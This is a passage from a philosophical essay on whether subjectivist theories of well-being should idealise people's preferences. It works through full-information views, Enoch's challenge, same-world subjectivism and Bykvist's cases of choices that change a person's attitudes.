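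Reports work well when the person already wants whatever she would enjoy. If a reliable friend tells Sobel that he would love pineapple, he doesn't need to taste it to want some. But Mira may believe every word of a report on how happy she would be on the farm and still rate farm life at 2. If she had felt that happiness herself, she might rate farm life much higher. Reports and experience can therefore produce different informed preferences, and a theorist who chooses between them may be deciding which life is better for Mira.

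### How much can she change?

Rosati argues that a person must appreciate information as well as have it. What someone can appreciate depends on her character, experiences and concerns, which together make up her perspective. The traits that help her to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. For example, a woman devout enough to feel the appeal of a convent may find nothing appealing in a life of cheerful mockery. So no single person could appreciate every life open to her. A theorist could add and remove traits until she could, but the actual woman might not then recognise the resulting person's judgements as having any authority over her.

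According to Gwern, Beaulieu replies in a thesis that enough memory would let someone appreciate quite different viewpoints, and that a person can welcome the changes in her desires that come with information. This reply has some force, since converts often remember their former outlook well and novelists can portray characters unlike themselves. The conflict between traits may therefore be less strict than Rosati's argument requires. But a person can remember an outlook without being moved by it, and a full-information theorist needs to know what would move the informed person.

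The limitations that the theorist removes may be part of what makes people care about things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as holding that these limitations have a fundamental role in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do". For example, choosing whom to spend an evening with matters to people partly because they have few evenings, and a being with unlimited time and memory might not see why it matters. Murphy compares this worry to the familiar complaint that Rawls's imaginary contractors are too detached from particular circumstances to have any basis for a decision.

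Loeb (1995) traces the difficulty to two intuitions that make full-information theories attractive. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be able to move her, as Railton's remark about alienation suggests. The epistemic intuition is that she is better placed to judge when she knows more. Loeb argues that no single theory can accommodate both.

Brandt keeps the informed person fairly close to the actual person by limiting the information to the science of her day. But then a scientific discovery could change what was good for her even if nothing in her own life changed, and people in an ignorant age could have been wrong about their good only in ways their own scientists could have corrected. Railton removes this limit, which satisfies the epistemic intuition. But Loeb argues that Railton's informed counterpart is so different from the actual person that it is hard to see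 how the counterpart's motivations, even those on her behalf, could be relevant to her good. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, notes that for this reason philosophers also suspect idealised theories of violating a version of the alienation constraint.

Gwern thinks Sobel and Loeb keep attributing human weaknesses to the ideal person. Sobel suggests, for example, that she might go mad from the difficulty of her choices, or find her actual self so pathetic that she wished it dead. A sufficiently powerful mind need not react in either way, and Gwern denies that the laws of human psychology limit which minds are possible.

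This reply convincingly answers worries about memory, speed and sanity. But it makes Loeb's dilemma worse, because the more powerful the ideal mind becomes, the less it resembles the woman whose good it is supposed to determine. Railton's proposal allows for her different circumstances, but it still relies on the counterpart to care about her in the right way, which no amount of information guarantees.

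### When informed selves disagree

Suppose someone could overcome these difficulties and construct a fully informed Mira. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there might be many fully informed versions of her, with different preferences, and no basis for choosing between them. He is writing about what is valuable relative to a person, in the sense of giving her reasons to act, but the argument applies equally to well-being.

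Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being favours a world of light bouncing between tiny machines, but can't explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. The actual Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies. The larger mind might be seeing something precious that he can't, or it might have become an alien whose preferences have nothing to do with him.

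The same doubt arises about smaller changes. In another of his examples, a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her informed self would have read it. She now thinks of the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Even if every informed version of her has read it, the order in which she learned things may matter. A version who read the novel first might see everything she learned afterwards in its light, while one who read it last might be unimpressed.

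Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right procedure for idealising a person's preferences. One is to look for a procedure that is best regardless of her attitudes, and full information is the obvious candidate. But if she is torn between two things she wants for their own sake, and the facts she has don't settle the matter, having all the facts may not settle it either.

The theorist could instead use whichever procedure the person herself actually favours. But she may be torn about that too, and her choice may be a mistake, since some people would be happy to fix their beliefs early and never examine them again. If the theorist appeals to the procedure she would favour once idealised, he must already know how to idealise her. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help, because the altruist who became an egoist would approve of having read the novel.

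These arguments leave open the possibility that reasonable idealisations of a person would converge, as Carlsmith allows, and he expects at least some agreement. For example, none of his remotely plausible informed selves would want to devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him whichever self's preferences set the standard.

A theorist could build on this agreement by saying that farm life is better for Mira if every reasonable way of informing her would lead her to prefer it, and that city life is better if every such way would lead her to prefer city life. If different ways of informing her would lead to different preferences, neither life is better, though the two need not be exactly equal. A reader of Gwern's essay makes a similar proposal and compares it to the word "bald", which nobody expects to sort every person into bald or not bald.

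This works well for Sobel's woman, provided that every informed version of her would reject the marriage. It helps Mira less if her informed versions would disagree. The theorist must also say which idealisations are reasonable, and if Carlsmith is right, she can't determine that from the facts alone.

Carlsmith concludes that people can consult their imagined informed selves but must in the end decide for themselves which to listen to. This is sensible advice for someone making a choice, but it would be a major concession as an account of well-being, because the informed self's preferences were supposed to determine what was good for a person before she decided anything.

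### Settling for partial information

Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Fumagalli defends such a theory in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. He regards the ideal version as extreme and untenable. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent, and the standard they must meet can vary with the person and the choice.

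A few summers of farming might be enough for Mira to meet this standard. She wouldn't have to lead every possible life or forget any of them, so the first-kiss case is not an objection to the standard.

Some economists object that theories like Fumagalli's presuppose an "inner rational agent", a person inside each of us whose coherent preferences our errors hide. Fumagalli replies that a theorist can state the conditions for informed preferences without supposing that such an agent exists. His main example is a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised for cases where people's choices vary with features of the situation that don't seem relevant to their welfare. On their method, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. If her choices vary, it is indeterminate which is better for her,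 unless some of them rest on demonstrable mistakes about the options.

Critics also doubt that anyone could reconstruct informed preferences from people's inconsistent behaviour. Fumagalli answers that the inconsistency is rarely pervasive enough to prevent this. If someone would pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how a seller describes it, an economist can still set upper and lower limits on what it is worth to her. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people whose choices were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) were willing to revise them once they noticed.

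This reply to the feasibility objections is convincing, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why satisfying informed preferences should constitute well-being. Fumagalli argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If these payoffs are good for people anyway, informed preferences are only a guide to what is good for them. If the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals, a theorist still has to say which goals count when new information changes them.

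Some critics say that weighing costs and benefits is unavoidably subjective. Fumagalli responds that this claim seems to presuppose a radical form of subjectivism, which faces serious objections, but subjectivists can hardly use that response themselves.

A modest standard may also leave some of the original mistakes uncorrected. Sobel could know the price and nutritional value of pineapple and still not know that he would love it. A theorist can easily raise the standard to include the taste of a fruit, but with larger choices, each step towards including what a life would be like brings back some of the difficulties about experience and perspective.

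Mira could meet Fumagalli's standard in the city or on the farm, since in either place she might know the other life well and prefer her own. If a theorist treats her location as irrelevant to her welfare, Bernheim and Rangel's method makes it indeterminate which life is better for her. If the theorist treats it as relevant, she has a well-informed preference in each world, and the theorist has to say which preference counts.

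## Whether subjectivists need to idealise

Full information may not settle which life is better for Mira, so a subjectivist might reasonably ask why we should appeal to it at all. If Mira's own attitudes make things good for her, it isn't obvious why the wants of an improved Mira, who doesn't exist, should matter.

### Enoch's dilemma

David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which challenges every theory that explains value by how people would respond under ideal conditions. As Sobel sets out the argument, subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count people's actual attitudes, but doing so gets too many cases wrong, because people want marriages that will make them miserable and don't want foods they would love. Counting idealised attitudes gets more cases right, but subjectivists can justify idealising only by giving up subjectivism.

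Enoch supports the claim about idealising with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time may have good reason to clean her watch, because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows, and a clean watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, she would have no reason of this kind to clean it, since a dirty watch would be right too. Enoch thinks the same is true of attitudes. If a person's attitudes only help her detect what is good for her, it makes sense to improve them. But if her attitudes make things good for her, as subjectivists hold, there seems to be nothing for improved attitudes to be more accurate about.

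The subjectivist could answer that she idealises because doing so gives the right verdicts about the marriage and the food. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that it does. But philosophers could devise many theories that give the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. A subjectivist who idealises for this reason may also be suspected of deciding in advance what is good for people and then adjusting their attitudes to match.

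Sobel doubts that this explains why so many philosophers have idealised. Critics of full-information theories often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted to rig a theory to yield verdicts she already believed would be unlikely to choose a standard whose verdicts are so hard to discover. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't give subjectivists a reason to idealise.

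David Lewis had suggested a reason to idealise. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more when they know more about it. A theorist who idealises might only be describing what people already do. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that some things are valuable independently of anyone's desires, and they are trying to find out which. He makes an exception for theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value, keeping the practice but dropping that belief. As Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the exception considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion.

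Other philosophers have answered Enoch by comparing value with colour. Even if a tomato is red only because it looks red to people, it makes sense to ask how it looks in daylight to someone with normal eyesight, and to ignore how it looks under a yellow street lamp. So one can specify the conditions for a response without supposing that the response tracks something independent of it. But daylight is a natural standard because people see so many things by it, whereas nobody has ever been fully informed. The comparison therefore allows for an idealising theory but doesn't explain why information should be the standard.

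### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel's own explanation begins with an example about ice cream. Someone testing which flavour a person likes best might have her cleanse her palate between tastings and make sure she is equally hungry for each. He might also vary the order, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first flavour, or even run the test double-blind. These precautions are meant to ensure that she responds to the taste of the ice cream rather than to something else, such as the toothpaste. The tester can take them without any prior view about which flavour is or ought to be her favourite.

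Sobel thinks that theorists of well-being have the same reason to inform people. Enoch is right that there must be some independent fact for the informed person to grasp, but that fact is what an option would be like for her, not its value. Once she has an accurate idea of the option, her response makes it good or bad for her. Without one, her desire is "in a sense, not actually for the option as it is", but for the option as she falsely imagines it. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart is picturing a happy marriage, but the marriage would not be happy. If she later says that it wasn't what she really wanted, Sobel thinks she is distinguishing the actual marriage from the one she imagined.

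This is a good answer to Enoch. If wanting something makes it good for a person, a subjectivist has good reason to check that the person wants that thing and not something else she has confused with it. The check doesn't require any view about what people ought to want.

It also indicates how much information a person needs. Mira can have an accurate idea of life on the farm without knowing the chemistry of its soil. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, in a similar theory about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required only accurate imagination. Another defence of idealising is that better-informed people are more rational, so their desires deserve authority. Sobel thinks this defence could work too, but he doubts that most subjectivists had it in mind, since it would seem to favour adding every truth, relevant or not.

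Sobel's explanation fits the wedding case better than the pineapple case. It gives a subjectivist a reason to discount a desire that rests on a false picture, but less reason to count a desire the person doesn't have. Someone who has never tried pineapple and doesn't want to has no desire for it that could rest on a false picture. To count the liking he would have for it, the subjectivist must also hold that a person's good can depend on what would please him as well as on what does.

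Enoch denies that subjectivists can use this thought so freely. He argues that the ideas behind subjectivism's appeal are reasons to use actual attitudes. Railton wanted a person's good to engage him, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as he actually is. Enoch thinks no subjectivist would have idealised if actual attitudes had given the right verdicts.

Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and they don't usually find the desires they form on that advice alien. But people often feel alienated from desires they actually have. If every actual desire counted, a smoker's good would include the cigarettes he wishes he didn't crave. So the requirement that a person's good must engage her is a poor reason to prefer actual desires to informed ones.

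Enoch would put a similar challenge to subjectivists who don't idealise. Hubin counts only what a person wants for its own sake, and Enoch asks why these desires should count when others don't. This question is easy to answer. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) supposes that he wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. Hearing them makes him better off, but turning on the player adds nothing. If it did, he would gain something even when the disc was blank.

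### Dorsey's argument about valuing

In *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017), Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. A theory that bases a person's good on what she values must explain both how her good depends on her values and what it is for her to value something. Dorsey idealises in explaining what valuing is, but not in explaining how a person's good depends on it. For something to be good for Mira, the actual Mira must value it, and it isn't enough that an improved Mira would.

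A person can desire something without valuing it. Suppose a man wants to live by the sea, but he is thinking of two weeks he spent there one July as a boy and has never considered the winters. If he would lose all interest once he did, it seems wrong to say that he values living by the sea, though he may value being on holiday. Dorsey therefore holds that a person values something only if she would favour it after fully considering the ways it might be. He also requires her attitudes to be minimally coherent, because it can be unclear what someone values when her attitudes conflict.

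Dorsey's proposal answers Enoch differently from Sobel's. To find out what a speaker means by a word, we may have to ask how he would use it in situations he has never met, but this doesn't replace him with a better speaker. Similarly, Dorsey asks what Mira would favour on reflection in order to find out what she already values. On his account, the central idea of subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

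### Lin's argument for the same-world view

Lin denies that subjectivists must idealise. He argues in his 2019 paper that same-world subjectivism accommodates the considerations that led Railton and Sobel to idealise, and that Dorsey's argument fails to show that subjectivists need anything more.

His claim about Railton is easy to support. Same-world subjectivists require a person to favour a thing in the world where she has it, so they rule out goods that would leave her unengaged. They arguably do this better than Railton does. In Railton's theory, a person's informed counterpart will know if she would be bored by everything the counterpart wants for her, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the counterpart will mind.

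Sobel wanted to count attitudes that respond to what an option is really like. Someone who likes pineapple when he eats it is responding to its taste, and the woman who is dismayed once she is married is responding to her actual marriage, not the one she imagined.

Same-world subjectivists also have a good reply to Enoch. They never improve anyone's attitudes, so they don't have to explain why improved attitudes count. They judge how well off a person actually is entirely by attitudes she actually has, as Enoch thinks subjectivists naturally would. They can still say that someone would benefit from a fruit he has no wish to try. Enoch could ask why a person's attitudes in the world of the option should matter when that world isn't actual. Same-world subjectivists can answer that she would have the good in that world, and that whether it suits her depends on what she is like when she has it.

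Dorsey's argument needs a different reply. A same-world subjectivist can deny that a person's good depends only on what she values in his demanding sense. Someone who enjoys a slice of pineapple and reaches for another likes it, whatever he would think after considering all the ways pineapple might be. A baby can like being warm, presumably without having considered anything. Valuing something may involve a disposition to favour it on reflection, but a subjectivist can base a person's good on simpler attitudes, such as liking and wanting.

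She could also accept Dorsey's account of valuing and ask in which world the person must value the thing. On reflection, Mira might favour the city if she lived there and the farm if she had moved. But a subjectivist who said this would be idealising within each world, so Lin's conclusion depends on the reply about simpler attitudes.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The same-world view works well for pineapple because nobody can eat a slice without finding out how it tastes. But people can have some other things without finding out what they are like. Ines has wanted for years to belong to an old society that she believes shelters refugees. She wants to belong for its own sake and not for the company, since she lives abroad and never goes to meetings. The society elects her, and she is proud of her membership until she dies. She would have been horrified to learn that the society actually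 swindles the refugees who come to it for help, but she never finds out.

Same-world subjectivism seems to imply that membership is a considerable basic good for Ines, because she strongly favours it in the world where she is a member. Sobel can deny this, since she wouldn't have kept her desire if she had had an accurate idea of the society. His verdict is more plausible. Ines no doubt enjoyed being proud, and a subjectivist can count that enjoyment as good for her, but it is much harder to believe that belonging to this society was itself good for her. Actual-world subjectivism faces the same problem if Ines actually joins, because her actual attitudes then rest on the mistake.

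A same-world subjectivist can reply, as in the case of Mira's mocking neighbours, that Ines never gets what she wants, because she wants to belong to a society that shelters refugees and this one doesn't. The reply uses Sobel's idea that a misinformed person may not want the option as it is, but it doesn't depend on what an informed Ines would prefer. Heathwood's assumption that desires are attitudes towards propositions helps make the reply precise. Ines gets what she wants if she wants it to be true that she belongs to this particular society, but if she wants it to be true that she belongs to a society that shelters refugees, her desire is frustrated for the rest of her life without her knowing it.

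It is hard to say which of these propositions she wants to be true. Ines has other false beliefs about the society. She thinks it dates from 1840, when it dates from 1860, but nobody would conclude that she had joined a different society from the one she wanted to join. We could separate the two mistakes by asking how she would react to learning the truth. She wouldn't mind about the date, but she would resign over the swindling. But this amounts to asking what she would want if she were better informed, which brings idealisation back much as Dorsey suggested, as part of the explanation of what a person favours.

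The subjectivist may be able to avoid this by treating Ines's likely response to the news only as evidence of what she wants, just as a person's answers under questioning are evidence of what he already believes. Her existing attitudes would settle what she wants. She cares about refugees, she wants to join because of what she thinks the society does for them, and its age is no part of her reason. If these facts are enough, a same-world subjectivist can give the right verdict about Ines without idealising.

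A different kind of ignorance supports the same-world view. A man loves a stew that his neighbour makes and has never wondered what meat is in it. It is horse, and he would be revolted to learn this. He has no false beliefs about the meat, and he doesn't love the stew for being free of horse. He eats it happily for years and comes to no harm. The same-world subjectivist can say that eating it was good for him. A full-information theorist has to deny this or find a reason to ignore the revulsion. Sobel could perhaps say that only information about what eating the stew is like should count, and the species of the animal doesn't change the taste. But if he left out facts that don't affect a person's experience, he would also have to leave out the fact that the society swindles refugees.

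Many people get some of what they want and wrongly believe they have the rest. A woman may be happily married for forty years and never learn that her husband has a second family. A same-world subjectivist can say that she got the shared life she wanted with him but not the fidelity she also wanted. If she would have left him had she known, someone who relies on her informed preference between marriage and separation might have to say that the marriage was worse for her than leaving. The mixed verdict seems more plausible, although some people will think that the deception spoiled everything.

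Lin's claim therefore holds up well for goods that people come to know by having them. For goods that people have without ever learning what they are like, the same-world view is plausible only with an account of what a person's attitudes are about. If that account has to include how she would respond to the truth, Dorsey is at least partly right.

### Other ways to avoid idealising

Heathwood deals with ill-informed desires by looking at what happens after people get what they want. In his main example, he is thirsty and wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the polluted water will make him ill. On the theory he defends, getting something a person wants for its own sake adds to their welfare, and failing to get it subtracts from their welfare, in proportion to the strength of the desire. The value of a life for the person living it is the sum of these gains and losses.

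Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and being ill would frustrate desires with a combined strength of 20. If he drinks, the total is 5 − 20 = −15, and if he stays thirsty, it is −5. Drinking therefore leaves him 10 points worse off overall, although quenching his thirst is a basic good. The theorist can say that getting what he wanted was bad for him without asking what he would have wanted if he had known about the pollution.

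A critic might insist that the drink did the man no good even in itself. Heathwood replies by comparing the man's two possible lives up to just before the illness begins. In one he has had his drink, and in the other his throat is still parched. Up to that point he is better off having drunk, by 5 to −5. Heathwood says the same of someone who avoids the dentist out of weakness of will. If that person were going to die straight after the appointment whatever he did, he would be better off skipping it and doing something he enjoyed.

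Sidgwick complained that the things people most want often turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", and he hoped that full information would prevent this by warning them. Heathwood deals with these disappointments by requiring that a person still want the thing while she is getting it, so nobody needs to work out what she would have wanted with better information.

Heathwood calls his theory actualist because it doesn't idealise. But when he compares two lives, he adds up the satisfactions and frustrations that each would contain, including the frustration of desires that the thirsty man would have only while ill. So he is in effect a same-world subjectivist when he compares options. An actual-world subjectivist could give the same reply only to the extent that the thirsty man, as things are, wants to avoid what the illness would bring.

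Ines is a harder case for this approach. The pollution is bad for the thirsty man because it makes him ill, but the fraud never affects Ines. She has no later frustrations to set against her satisfied desire, so her total is higher if she joins. Like other same-world subjectivists, Heathwood would have to say either that she never got what she wanted or that membership was good for her after all.

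Murphy also defends a theory without an information condition. He thinks desire theorists should respond to the criticisms of informed desires by returning to people's actual desires. A defender of such a theory can explain many mistakes by asking which desire a person's other desires derive from. In an example of Williams's, a man wants to drink from a bottle that he thinks contains gin, but it contains petrol. As Sobel says, his only mistake is about the means to something he wants. He wants gin, and drinking petrol wouldn't give him that. This explanation is simpler than one that refers to an informed version of him. It is less useful for the wedding, because the woman may want to marry this man for his own sake, and not merely as a means to happiness.

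### Taking people's enthusiasms at face value

Lemaire defended a "stringent" actualism in 2016, four years before his paper on adaptive preferences. He thinks that nothing can be good for a person unless it would matter to her if she considered it, and that whatever does matter to her is thereby good for her. Sobel and Dorsey can't accept the second claim, because both discount desires that wouldn't survive better information.

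Lemaire's example is a young man who is thrilled by everything to do with philosophy and badly wants a career in it. He has a poor idea of what the career involves, and if he understood it he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. He has no such wish now, and he gets annoyed when anyone tries to correct him. On Sobel's view, as Lemaire reads it, activism would be good for the young man and philosophy would not. Dorsey also requires that the person already favour the thing, so on his view neither career is good for the young man. Lemaire thinks philosophy is good for him because it matters to him so much. To disregard his enthusiasm would be unacceptably paternalistic, and Lemaire thinks the most natural explanation is that doing so would neglect part of his good.

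Another natural explanation is that adults are entitled to make many of their own choices, including bad ones. Overriding a man's choice of career can wrong him even if the career would do him no good. Lemaire accepts that objectivists will treat the ethics of paternalism as a separate matter, and addresses his argument to people who became subjectivists partly because they dislike paternalism. But they too can object to paternalism without holding that everything a person cares about is good for him.

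Lemaire has a better argument against judging goods from a single, fully informed point of view. Someone who is learning about wine enjoys being surprised by a bottle he expected to dislike, and even growing tired of an early favourite. If he drank only the wines he would choose as an expert, he would miss all this. The beginning of a love affair is good partly because the lovers don't yet know each other. If we judged it as if they did, we would be judging something more like the relationship they might have years later.

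This objection applies even if full information is possible. Railton can answer it, though, because an informed counterpart might well want her less informed self to discover wine slowly and fall in love with someone she barely knows. Same-world subjectivists can also agree with Lemaire, because they count the novice's pleasure as the novice feels it.

Lemaire still wants to leave room for criticising what people want, but he thinks the criticism must be based on their own attitudes. A friend could point out to the young man, for example, that an academic career might take him away from people he cares about. Lemaire also allows that a person's attitudes towards a thing develop as she gets to know it, and he would judge how good it is for her at any given time by the attitudes she has then. This works well for a wine that someone drinks and comes to like, but a theory that counts only actual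 attitudes still has difficulty with a wine that someone would have loved but never opened.

### Whether the motivating idea can be stated

Enoch, Sobel and Lemaire all rely on the thought that a person's good must suit her, but they draw incompatible conclusions from it. Königs notes in his 2022 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* that philosophers have called this thought the "beating heart" of subjectivism. He doubts that anyone has stated it satisfactorily, which may help explain the disagreement.

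Königs sets three tests for a statement that could support subjectivism, which he calls Distinctness, Exclusiveness and Explicitness. Roughly, the statement must do more than restate subjectivism, it must not be equally acceptable to rival theorists, and it must spell out what metaphors such as "fit" and "resonate" leave vague. It is hard to pass all three tests. The claim that a person's good must resonate with her isn't explicit. The claim that things are good for her only because of her attitudes is explicit, but it just restates subjectivism. Fanciullo's weaker requirement does more than restate subjectivism, but hedonists can accept it too, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer subjectivism to hedonism.

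The same-world view suggests another candidate, that nothing is good for a person if she would be indifferent to it while she had it. This is fairly explicit, and it doesn't imply that her attitudes make things good. But a hedonist can also accept it, at least if he thinks that nobody is indifferent to her own pleasure, so it seems to fail the test of Exclusiveness.

Subjectivists could reply that the test of Distinctness is too demanding. Some principles are plausible as they stand, and a philosopher who finds subjectivism plausible when she considers it may not need a further principle to support it. She can reasonably believe this, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share her reaction.

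A more promising answer is to argue from cases. Sobel observes that people generally let desires settle matters of mere taste. One person is better off with chocolate ice cream and another with vanilla, and the obvious explanation is that they like different flavours. An objective-list theorist won't want to put either flavour on her list. She can list enjoyment instead, but then a subjectivist will ask what makes an experience enjoyable if not that the person likes it. This argument doesn't depend on any general claim about fit. But Sobel admits that subjectivism is much more contentious outside matters of taste, and Mira's choice between the city and the farm is not a matter of mere taste.

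If subjectivists give this answer, they can't also use the idea of fit to decide whether to idealise. Enoch's claim that they should start with actual attitudes would lose its main support, and so would Lemaire's case for strict actualism. Subjectivists would instead have to choose between informed, actual-world and same-world attitudes by seeing which theory best explains the cases. Enoch's complaint that getting the cases right is not enough to justify a theory has less force against a subjectivist who relied on cases from the start.

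## Comparing lives when the choice changes the attitudes

According to actual-world subjectivists, city life is better for Mira if she stays in the city, but farm life is better for her if she moves. This makes the theory hard to use for someone who hasn't yet decided. Bricker (1980) noticed a related difficulty in *Prudence*. He judges whether someone has led a prudent life by her own concept of the good, but her values change as she does. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asked what it is prudent for someone to do when her action will shape her preferences. In papers from 2007 and 2010, he asked which life is better for such a person.

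### Regret either way

In one of Bykvist's examples, a person, here called Clara, is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that hers falls short and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Suppose she would rate the two lives as follows.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
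| Clara's attitudes if she marries | 4 | 7 |
| Clara's attitudes if she stays single | 7 | 4 |

Actual-world subjectivists use the row for the life Clara actually leads. If she marries, they conclude that single life would have been better for her, by 7 to 4, and if she stays single, they conclude that married life would have been better by the same margin. Their view therefore implies that she chooses the worse life whatever she does. Same-world subjectivists compare the 4 she would give married life if married with the 4 she would give single life if single, and conclude that the two lives are equally good for her.

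In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) calls such choices "self-frustrating", a term borrowed from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. Bykvist thinks these choices reveal two faults in actual-world subjectivism. Suppose Clara stays single. The theory then implies that married life is better for her, but that it would be worse for her than single life if she led it. Bykvist thinks a life can't be better for someone unless it would still be better for her if she led it.

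Bykvist's other objection concerns deliberation. Clara has to predict what she will choose before she can work out which life is better for her. But Bykvist holds that a rational person can't deliberate about whether to do something while she believes that she will do it, or that she won't. This is questionable, since someone who is sure she will accept a job can still go over the reasons for taking it. But even if the claim is false, Clara has a problem, because the more confident she becomes that she will marry, the more reason the theory gives her to stay single, and vice versa.

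Decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if the chooser's attitudes would support it once she had made it. Neither of Clara's options is ratifiable, so if a defender said that the right choice is a ratifiable one, Clara would have no right choice.

### Approval either way

Bykvist's philosopher, who can teach in Oxford or play the fiddle in Sweden, has the opposite problem. He will prefer whichever life he chooses, so his choice is self-confirming. Bykvist gives a grid that could represent the case. Positive numbers stand for favouring a life, zero for a neutral attitude and negative numbers for disfavouring it.

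| | Oxford life | Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| His attitudes in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

If an actual-world subjectivist goes to Oxford, Oxford scores 0 for him and Sweden −2. If he goes to Sweden, Sweden scores 8 and Oxford 6. He will therefore approve of whichever choice he makes, so checking whether a choice is ratifiable doesn't help him decide either. A same-world subjectivist compares Oxford's 0 with Sweden's 8 and concludes that Sweden is better for him. This seems right if the numbers are right, since in Oxford he would not care for his life, and would prefer it only because he thought fiddling would be worse.

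People often recommend a choice by saying "you'll be glad you did it". Pettigrew thinks this reasoning is always mistaken because it compares two numbers in the same row, which both measure how the person would value the options after making that choice. In the philosopher's case, it would recommend both Oxford and Sweden. Pettigrew thinks the philosopher should instead compare how he would value Oxford if he went there with how he would value Sweden if he went there.

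### Can actual-world subjectivists avoid the instability?

One way to make the theory stable is to let "actual" always refer to the world we are in. If Clara in fact stays single, her attitudes as a single woman determine how good both lives are for her, even in the world where she marries. It is no longer true that married life would have been worse for her if she had led it.

Bykvist objects that the theory would then be too insensitive to changes in a person. However different Clara became after marrying, the attitudes of the single Clara would determine how well her married life went. The theory also couldn't be applied to people who never exist. A couple might wonder which of two lives would have been better for a child they decided not to have, but that child has no attitudes in the actual world. Using actual-world attitudes also doesn't help Clara before she chooses, because she doesn't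 yet know which world is actual.

A more practical solution is to count only the attitudes she has when she chooses, which are the same whether or not she marries. On this view, if she now prefers marriage, then marriage is better for her. But then how well her marriage goes for her depends on what she wanted before it began. Her later disappointment would count only if she already wanted to avoid it. This is like judging the man who dreaded skydiving at forty by what he wanted at thirty.

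Clara might also stop preferring marriage once she learns that she would be dissatisfied as a wife. Bykvist allows that this would solve the problem for people who want to be married only if they would still want it, and he suspects that many people now think of marriage this way. But ideals are usually not conditional like this. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred doesn't think it would stop being sacred if she lost her enthusiasm. Similarly, a man can want to be honest in the future even if he no longer cares about honesty by then. Learning how their attitudes will change need not change what such people want.

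### Preferring a life and its being better

Such problems can arise even without the change in preferences that Clara and the philosopher would undergo. Bykvist describes a case in which a person prefers the same life whichever she leads, yet two natural subjectivist principles contradict each other. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other, which he calls Dominance in 2007 and Comparative Endorsement in 2010, is that one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

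Suppose a woman could become a surgeon or run a café. As a surgeon, she would be neutral about her own life and mildly dislike the idea of running the café. As a café owner, she would like nearly everything, including her own life, but she would like the idea of being a surgeon even more. The grid below uses Bykvist's numbers for these attitudes.

| | Surgeon's life | Café owner's life |
|---|---|---|
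| Her attitudes as a surgeon | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes as a café owner | 8 | 6 |

By the first principle, the café owner's life is good for her and the surgeon's life is not, because she would not favour the surgeon's life. So the surgeon's life can't be better for her than the café owner's. But she would prefer the surgeon's life whichever life she led, so by the second principle it is better for her. The two principles therefore can't both be true. The argument uses only whether she favours a life and which life she prefers, so it doesn't require comparing the strength of her attitudes in different worlds.

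Bykvist gives up the second principle. In support, he describes someone who would rate two lives at −20 each if she led the first, and at 20 each if she led the second. In neither case would she prefer one life to the other. A theory based only on her preferences would therefore imply that the lives are equally good for her, although she would detest the first and love the second.

The second principle also leads to a circle when there are three lives. Suppose a person would rank them as follows.

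| The life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

Suppose someone would prefer life A to life B whichever she led, so A is better for her than B. In the same way, B is better for her than C, and C is better than A. The ranking she would have in each life is consistent, but the theorist cannot recommend any of the three as best.

These are good reasons to reject the principle, but rejecting it means sometimes disagreeing with people's own preferences about their lives. Same-world subjectivists who tell Mira that the farm is better for her disagree with her present preference, though they agree with the one she would have there. When they recommend the café, they disagree with the preference the woman would have in either life. This may be hard to accept for anyone who became a subjectivist because she thought people should have the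 final say about what is good for them.

Bykvist can reply that the woman does have the last word on each life, as the person leading it. And if she prefers surgery while knowing that she would feel nothing for the life that follows, this is probably because she thinks that life more worthwhile, and a life can be more worthwhile without being better for the person who leads it.

Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then serves the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes him hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less, then serves the ice cream. The diner will prefer the ice cream whichever menu he picks, but he should obviously pick the one with the sorbet.

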